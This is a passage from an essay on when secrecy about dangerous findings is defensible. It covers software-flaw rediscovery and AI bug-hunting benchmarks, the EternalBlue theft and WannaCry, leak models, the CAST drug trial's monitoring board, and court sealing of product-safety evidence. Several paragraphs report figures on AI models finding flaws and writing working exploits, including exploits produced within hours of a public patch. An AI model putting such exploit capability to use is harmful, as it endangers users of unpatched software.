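Neither team could measure how often a rival finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which is what matters most to a government. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made this objection to the RAND study. Even public rediscoveries go unrecorded. Two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, also disagreed with RAND and put the average life of an exploit closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero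 Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

### Duplicates in 2026

All these records predate the AI tools that many people now run on the same code. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau as saying that reports to the Linux kernel's private security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Tarreau said that most of the new reports were correct and that duplicates were arriving daily, which had never happened before.

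Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing program Samba, estimated in the mailing-list debate over embargoes that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were being reported more than once. PentesterLab (2026) describes an AI bug-hunting system with 126 findings, 35 of them (28%) duplicates. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effect on software flaws, describes a flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. In October 2026 three parties reported it within six weeks, and attackers tried to use it before the embargo ended.

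Bagnall's figure of a third is well above the 2017 figure of 12.7%. Bagnall didn't say over what period other people found that third of secret flaws, so calculating a half-life requires assuming one. If the period were a 90-day embargo, the half-life would be about five months.

There is good evidence of a change but poor evidence for any particular rate. The reports come from popular open-source programs, where duplicates are most likely, and are based mostly on maintainers' impressions. Another contributor to the same debate had reported about a dozen bugs to a major project and heard of no duplicates.

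In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten cheap models could find 95 flaws that a stronger AI system, from their company AISLE, had already discovered. They gave the models the files containing each flaw, but no description of it, and ran each model four times. The best model found 65. Every model found the same 21 flaws when given an extra security briefing on the code, and none found 11 others. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but 31% of those in C, in which much basic infrastructure is written.

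*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six harder flaws linked to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none, although each model was told which file to search.

Both experiments overstate what a stranger would find in one attempt, because naming the file makes the task much easier. But an attacker can keep trying, and in AISLE's test three extra runs added 12 to 20 flaws per model. The results suggest that a single half-life no longer describes software flaws well, because anyone can find some of them for a few dollars, while others stay hidden until better models arrive.

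A withheld finding may not stay secret for long. Lbath and colleagues report that, in a comparison by Anthropic, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, produced complete working exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic's partners received Mythos. On twelve security benchmarks, downloadable models trailed closed ones by about eight months.

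Faster rediscovery has not clearly led to faster attacks. Lbath and colleagues used the US government's list of exploited flaws and found that the median time from publication to listing stayed between two and five days from 2022 to 2026, counting only flaws listed within 90 days. By contrast, *AI finds plenty of security flaws but almost none of them get exploited* (Joos, 2026) reports VulnCheck figures in which the median time to a first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI helped to discover.

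### The theft of EternalBlue

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for their own use. The "equities" are competing interests, which Ablon (2017), in slides on the RAND research, lists as defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with allies. Under a charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency submits a new flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, other agencies say whether they want it disclosed, and a review board settles disagreements. Each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. Some flaws never reach the board, for instance because a foreign partner supplied them on condition of secrecy.

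EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Some officials had worried about what would happen if the agency lost control of it, but it was producing valuable intelligence.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. How it got them has never been publicly established. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, appeared on 12 May. It used EternalBlue to spread itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and it disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The American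 and British governments blamed North Korea.

RAND's rate of 5.76% a year covers only flaws that become public in the ordinary way, not through theft. At that rate, a flaw has a 74% chance of staying secret for five years, so keeping this one would have looked reasonable. But a thief gets a working exploit as well as knowledge of the flaw, so the damage can come much faster than after an independent discovery.

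Microsoft's patch was 59 days old when WannaCry struck, so the victims were people who had not installed it. Supporters of keeping flaws secret can point to this, but the NSA could have warned Microsoft years earlier, and hospitals are slow to update their computers. A holder that plans to warn people only after a theft is relying on noticing the theft and on everyone patching within weeks.

Using a secret can also expose it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China began using versions of related NSA tools in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec suggested that the group might have rebuilt the tools after observing an NSA attack. None of the exploit developers RAND interviewed believed that a customer had ever exposed one of their exploits by using it, but they did not know what their customers did with the exploits.

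### How the number of insiders matters

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes modelled how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes wanted to test conspiracy theories, but the same arithmetic applies to anyone who shares a dangerous finding. If each of N insiders has a probability p of exposing the secret in a given year, the chance of exposure within t years is

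L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes used three secrets that came out to estimate the chance that a person who knows a secret will leak it in a given year. The secrets were the NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to about 245 in a million.

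Suppose 1,000 people know a secret for ten years. The lowest estimate gives a 4% chance of exposure, and the highest gives 89%.

That range is a good reason not to rely on the model for forecasts. Its critics also object that Grimes used only secrets that had been exposed, which makes people seem more likely to leak than they are, and that he guessed the numbers of insiders. Tuskegee is also an odd example of a secret, since the researchers published their results in medical journals. The formula breaks down for very large groups. Even if everyone on Earth knew the secret, it would give only a 63% chance of exposure in the first year.

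People may also be quicker to expose wrongdoing than to reveal something they agree should stay private, such as a recipe for a toxin. The useful part of the model is that, when p is small, the risk of a leak is roughly proportional to the number of insiders multiplied by the time, so sharing a finding with twice as many people raises that risk about as much as keeping it secret for twice as long.

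### What silence gives away

In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee to review American papers on uranium fission before journals printed them. Leo Szilard's earlier appeal for silence had failed when a French team published anyway. Breit's system was voluntary, but authors had a reason to cooperate because a delayed paper kept its submission date, which let them claim priority later. After the war, journals printed some of these papers with those dates.

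In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh to see how others had responded to the discovery. He found no responses, and the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

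The Soviet government began its own programme later that year. Flerov's letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since 1941. Although the silence revealed that a programme existed, Breit's committee still kept useful data secret, including American measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got discouraging results and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

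An AI company that publishes reassuring test results and withholds alarming ones can reveal the alarming ones in the same way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Developers withhold the results for all 100 and, for commercial reasons, for 45 of the 900 harmless models. A reader who notices that a model's result is missing can then infer a 69% chance that the model is dangerous (100 out of 145), up from 10%.

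The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers have a milder version of this weakness, because a worse result can move about half of the items to a more restricted tier. A reader who got a full account of a company's last model but only a one-line risk rating for the next can guess that the results were worse.

The standard remedy is to decide what to publish, and when, before seeing the result, so that a gap in the details doesn't reveal it. A company could withhold its detailed analysis and sample questions every time, even when they are harmless, and publish the same short list of facts for every model. Intelligence agencies follow a similar rule when they refuse to confirm or deny even claims that are plainly false. The public loses some harmless detail, which makes the tests harder to check. An alarming conclusion still comes out if the list includes the main conclusion, and leaving it off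 the list would mean not warning the public of the danger.

### How long a delay has to last

A delay is worthwhile if it gives defenders time to finish their work. If secrets have a half-life of h, the chance that one lasts for a time T is 2^(−T/h). The table gives this chance for three periods. Chrome flaws reported by outsiders took a median of up to 45 days to fix in 2026. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days. Google has given itself roughly three years to replace its cryptography.

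| Half-life | Lasts 45 days | Lasts 120 days | Lasts 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12 years, from RAND's median year** | 99% | 98% | 84% |
| **5 years, from Herr and colleagues** | 98% | 96% | 66% |
| **5 months, illustration for AI-found flaws** | 82% | 58% | Under 1% |

These figures are upper limits because they leave out theft, leaks and inference. At the 2017 rates, nearly any defence that takes a few months could be ready in time. With a half-life of five months, a finding has about a 57% chance of staying secret for four months and less than a 1% chance of staying secret for three years. Google's secret circuits needed a three-year delay, but others matched them within about two months.

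Defenders have not sped up to match. Lbath and colleagues found that the Zero Day Initiative's median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. When finders sent flaws in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of them. If nobody is working on a fix, secrecy leaves users exposed to whoever finds the flaw next, with no benefit to them.

Mythos Preview could write browser exploits within hours of seeing a public patch, so publishing a fix can reveal the flaw while most users are still vulnerable. Bagnall therefore thought AI had made it more important for everyone to patch at the same time, even if embargoes were becoming harder to keep.

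Fixing a flaw faster can do more to prevent a leak before the repair than guarding the secret. Chrome's developers took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix bugs whose reports credited an AI system. Even with a half-life of five months, a secret has an 89% chance of lasting 26 days.

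## Who counts as knowing, and who must act

Keeping a finding secret for 26 days helps defenders only if someone is required to act on it during that time. An organization that suspects a danger can pay an outsider to investigate and hold the result, much as a depositor uses an information escrow. The organization may want the right people to act on the finding, or it may want to be able to say later that it never knew.

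### Wilful blindness

Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied it. The fryer carried no US patent markings because Pentalpha had bought it overseas. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to advise whether its own fryer infringed any patents but, as the law firm Finnegan notes, did not tell the lawyer it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent. When SEB sued, Pentalpha argued that it had not known about the patent.

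In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), named after Pentalpha's parent company, the U.S. Supreme Court treated Pentalpha as if it had known because it had been wilfully blind. A person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. National Law Review's *Turning Blind Eye to Critical Facts Leads to Induced Infringement* quotes the Court as saying that such a person "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts". It is not enough for a person to be reckless, by merely knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, or negligent, by not knowing of a risk they should have known about.

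Courts usually justify the willful ignorance doctrine by saying that avoiding a fact is as culpable as knowing it. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that this is only sometimes true. *Review of Criminally Ignorant* illustrates the doctrine with a shoe shop owner whose friend offers brand-name trainers cheaply. Suppose the owner thinks they are probably stolen but buys them without asking. In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine*, Sarch bases his account on a duty to investigate reasonably. The owner is reckless in buying the shoes and also at fault for not asking. If the second fault is serious enough, the two together are as bad as knowingly buying stolen goods. If the owner had a good reason not to ask, such as fear of violence, the two together may not be as bad.

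Suppose a company suspects that one of its electric heaters catches fire. It pays a laboratory to test the heater and send the results to a law firm that must not pass them on, and it keeps selling the heater. If customers' complaints have already convinced the managers that the heater is probably dangerous, the company meets both of the Court's requirements, and the contract with the laboratory is the deliberate step. If the managers think the chance is only 10%, the company does not meet the first requirement. Sarch's duty is harder to escape, because the reason for investigating is to stop sales if the heater is dangerous, and nobody who sees the results can do that.

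The answer changes if the laboratory can order the company to stop selling when more than an agreed number of heaters overheat. The managers still don't see the results, but sales will stop if they are bad.

A company could also escape the doctrine of wilful blindness by never looking hard enough to become suspicious. Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, sees a similar gap in the law on lawyers and accountants, who have reasons not to discover their clients' fraud. The doctrine covers conscious efforts to stay ignorant, and he would extend the law to people who recklessly let their ignorance continue.

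### Why clinical trials keep doctors ignorant

In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who a placebo, because knowing could affect how they behave and judge the results. They usually don't see the running totals either, since an early lead that may be luck could persuade doctors to stop enrolling patients. But if nobody looks at the results until the end, the drug could be killing people in the meantime.

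In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, a trial of stopping antibiotics early, the data monitoring committee consists of two clinicians and a statistician who work elsewhere and did not help design the study. They review the results after 40, 100 and 200 patients. The trial's leaders learn only whether the committee recommends continuing.

A committee needs to see the benefits as well as the harms, because a side effect that would be unacceptable in a cold remedy may be tolerable in a drug that saves lives. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) emphasized this more in 2024 than in its earlier guidance.

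### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very well. Doctors were already prescribing them and widely believed the drugs would also save lives, although no trial had shown this.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) sponsored a trial of these two drugs and a third, moricizine, with a planned enrolment of 4,400 patients. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs. Those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned either the drug that had worked or a placebo. The designers had planned to test only for a benefit, and the trial had a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in sudden deaths.

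DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the monitoring board first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began. The board added a boundary for harm, a difference in deaths at which it would consider stopping the trial. Such a boundary has to be stricter than an ordinary statistical test, because a board that checks the data several times has several chances to mistake bad luck for harm. The board made the boundary advisory so that it could also use its judgment.

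| Board meeting | Deaths on the drugs | Deaths on placebo | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **September 1988, all three drugs** | 19 of 571 (sudden deaths) | 3 of 576 (sudden deaths) | Meet again in six months |
| **April 1989, encainide and flecainide** | 56 of 730 | 22 of 725 | Stop both drugs |
| **April 1991, moricizine, first two weeks of treatment** | 12 (sudden deaths) | 3 (sudden deaths) | Meet again in three months |
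| **July 1991, moricizine, first two weeks of treatment** | 15 (sudden deaths) | 3 (sudden deaths) | Stop the trial |

In September 1988 the board saw results for two groups labelled only X and Y. It had chosen to hide which group was which to stay objective, and could break the code whenever it wanted. There had been 19 deaths in one group and 3 in the other. If the drugs had no effect, a split at least that bad for them would happen by chance about once in 2,300 trials. But these were only about 5% of the deaths the board expected by the end, and it left the code unbroken.

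The results got worse. NHLBI saw uncoded figures on 13 February 1989, and the board saw them on 2 March. The board asked for a check that nobody had mixed up the groups and a search for deaths that hospitals had not yet reported. In April the checks confirmed the figures, and the trial had crossed the boundary for harm. The board told NHLBI the same day. The investigators learned the next day, and regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden were told immediately. The public heard soon afterwards because doctors were giving the drugs to many people outside the trial.

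The preliminary report, *Effect of encainide and flecainide on mortality in a randomized trial* (1989), gives death rates of 7.7% on the drugs and 3.0% on placebo after an average of ten months, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo, but DeMets and Friedman's table shows that these figures include eight people whom doctors resuscitated.

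### What made the ignorance defensible

The trial's doctors had deliberately avoided learning the results. They were not wilfully blind in the Court's sense, because they expected the drugs to help, but that expectation was wrong and would have been a poor defence by itself. Their better defence was the board, which had the expertise to interpret the deaths, a boundary set before any deaths occurred, and a sponsor that could stop the treatment.

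The board's decision in September 1988 is harder to defend. One group had six times as many sudden deaths as the other, and the board chose not to find out which group was taking the drugs. Its members may have guessed that it was the group with fewer deaths, in which case they did not believe that harm was highly probable. But Sarch's duty of reasonable investigation would still apply, and the board could have broken the code in minutes.

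DeMets and Friedman point out that the September figures were incomplete. Those figures had crossed the boundary for harm, but with the missing reports the split would have been 22 to 10, which would not have crossed it. By chance alone, a split at least that bad for the drugs would happen about once in 40 trials. If the board had stopped the trial and the evidence had then weakened, doctors might have gone on prescribing the drugs. That is a good reason not to have stopped in September, but it doesn't justify leaving the code unbroken. If the board had known that the excess deaths were among patients taking the drugs, it could have ordered the search for missing reports then, instead of in March.

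The board was quicker to look in 1991. As soon as it saw a 12-to-3 split in the moricizine trial, it checked which group was getting the drug. But it waited three months before stopping the trial, and three more patients on the drug died suddenly in their first two weeks of treatment.

### Courts that sealed evidence of danger

American courts also hold findings about dangerous products. When someone sues a manufacturer, the two sides exchange internal documents, usually under a protective order that keeps them confidential. If either side files a document with the court to support an argument, the law presumes that the public can read it. A judge normally needs a compelling reason to seal it and has to explain the decision.

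To find out how often judges allowed sealing, Reuters used machine learning to search 90 million court actions in 3.2 million federal civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016. Judges had allowed it in at least 65% of product-liability cases (Levine and Girion, 2019, *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News*). That figure includes cases where the sealed material was legitimately secret, such as medical records, so four reporters spent several months reading the dockets of 115 of the largest product-liability cases from the previous 20 years, which combined nearly 250,000 individual claims.

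Reuters (2019) found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of the 115 cases it examined. In 85% of those cases, they gave no explanation. Reuters counted only cases in which public passages made clear what the sealed material was about, so it probably missed some. Lawyers challenged the secrecy in 23 of 55 cases, and judges nearly always refused to unseal the evidence.

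West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, accusing it of misleading doctors about the drug's risks, including by claiming that one dose reliably lasted 12 hours. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) reports that in 2004 Judge Booker Stephens ruled that Purdue's internal documents could convince a jury. He kept the documents sealed, and Purdue settled for $10 million. Stephens told Reuters that he had sealed the case "because both sides agreed and asked me to seal it". Doctors learned of the documents' contents in 2016, after someone leaked copies to the *Los Angeles Times*.

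In another case, the lawyer Philip Thomas asked to show 21 of Purdue's documents to the FDA, not to the public. Purdue objected that they were trade secrets, and in 2010 a federal judge agreed. Purdue later said it had given the agency "all or most" of the documents itself.

Reuters could not show how many deaths the secrecy caused. Some 245,000 Americans died of overdoses while the West Virginia evidence was sealed, but many would have died anyway, and Purdue denies that it hid relevant safety information. Two other cases are better evidence that openness would have helped. After a judge refused to seal its records in 2014, Remington recalled a rifle that could fire by itself. By then, people had blamed the fault for nearly 200 deaths. The US government raised its standard for car roofs in 2009, five years after a judge released General Motors records at the request of plaintiffs who wanted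 to show them to regulators.

### The case for sealing

Federal judges have defended sealing in testimony to Congress. Story (2019), in *Statement of the Honorable Richard W. Story*, argued that a company should not have to reveal trade secrets to competitors to defend a patent, and that refusing confidentiality can prevent settlements and so delay compensation. He said that sealing is the exception, that outsiders can object to it, and that appeal courts can correct mistakes.

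Kravitz (2009), in *Statement of the Honorable Mark R. Kravitz*, opposed a bill that would have made judges consider public safety before granting a protective order. Judges usually receive these requests before the parties have exchanged any documents, and a single gigabyte of documents can run to 50,000 pages. Companies also hand over more when they know it will stay confidential. He said the public can still read the original complaint, which normally describes the alleged danger.

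Kravitz was right that a judge cannot read everything, but his argument is weaker once a lawyer has picked out the important documents and filed them, as West Virginia's lawyers did. A public complaint is also a poor substitute for evidence. West Virginia accused Purdue in 2001, but without seeing Purdue's own records, a doctor had little reason to believe the accusation over the company's denial.

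A later study supports Story on how rare sealing is but not on how carefully judges do it. Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*, examined more than 2 million federal civil cases filed from 2005 to 2011. About 3% had a sealed document, but judges granted roughly 90% of requests to seal. Because lawyers might be making only good requests, the researchers read more than 600 sealing orders. Half cited no legal standard, and only 3% contained a specific finding of fact. Another study they cite found that outsiders intervened in fewer than 0.3% of cases with a request to seal.

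### When handing over a finding is enough

The courts had the evidence, but nobody had made them responsible for warning anyone. Comparing the courts with the trial suggests four conditions under which a person who gives a finding to a holder has done their duty.

| Condition | Arrhythmia trial | West Virginia case |
|---|---|---|
| **The holder can judge the finding and examines it in time** | Yes, though it could have looked sooner | The judge relied on the evidence but did not assess whether to keep it secret |
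| **The parties agree beforehand what should prompt a warning** | An advisory boundary for harm | Nothing |
| **The holder has to warn someone who can prevent the harm** | The board reported to NHLBI | Nobody had to tell the FDA |
| **The person warned has to act or explain why not** | NHLBI had to decide whether to continue | Nobody received a warning |

None of these requires publication. The warning can be as short as a recommendation to stop, as in the antibiotic trial, or it can be a list of warning signs that leaves out the weapons knowledge behind them, as in Anthropic's nuclear partnership.

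One objection is that sharing a secret lets everyone blame someone else, as the OxyContin case shows. The judge said both sides had asked for secrecy, the state's deputy attorney general said agreeing to it was routine and necessary to get the evidence, and Purdue also called protective orders routine. People who tried to disclose secrets took a risk. David Egilman, an expert witness in a lawsuit over another drug, gave company records to the *New York Times* and later paid the manufacturer $100,000. A holder therefore needs legal protection for giving a warning as well as a duty to give one.

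The trial had this problem too. NHLBI saw the alarming figures 17 days before the board did, and it took about nine weeks from then to stop the drugs. Much of that time was spent checking the data, but patients were still taking the drugs.

Naming the person responsible for each step helps. In *Pragmatic, randomized, blinded trial to shorten pharmacologic treatment of newborns*, the monitoring committee makes recommendations, but the directors of two US government research bodies are responsible for any decision to change or halt the trial, so they must answer for it if the trial continues after the committee recommends stopping. The sponsor must also ensure that reports of deaths reach the committee promptly. A sponsor that never checks lets its ignorance continue in the way Sarch criticises, even if it has taken no deliberate step to avoid the truth.

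Courts could meet more of these conditions without unsealing anything. In 2016 the US road safety agency advised judges to let lawyers share safety evidence with it even under a secrecy order. The consumer product regulator followed, but by 2019 the FDA had not. Such an exception lets lawyers warn the regulator but doesn't require them to, and a lawyer whose client wants a quick settlement may prefer to keep quiet. Stanford Law School's *Sealing Order Reform* (2026) proposes paying the legal fees of outsiders who successfully challenge secrecy, which would give them a reason to act. But outsiders can only challenge secrecy they know about, so the duty to warn has to fall on someone who has seen the evidence.
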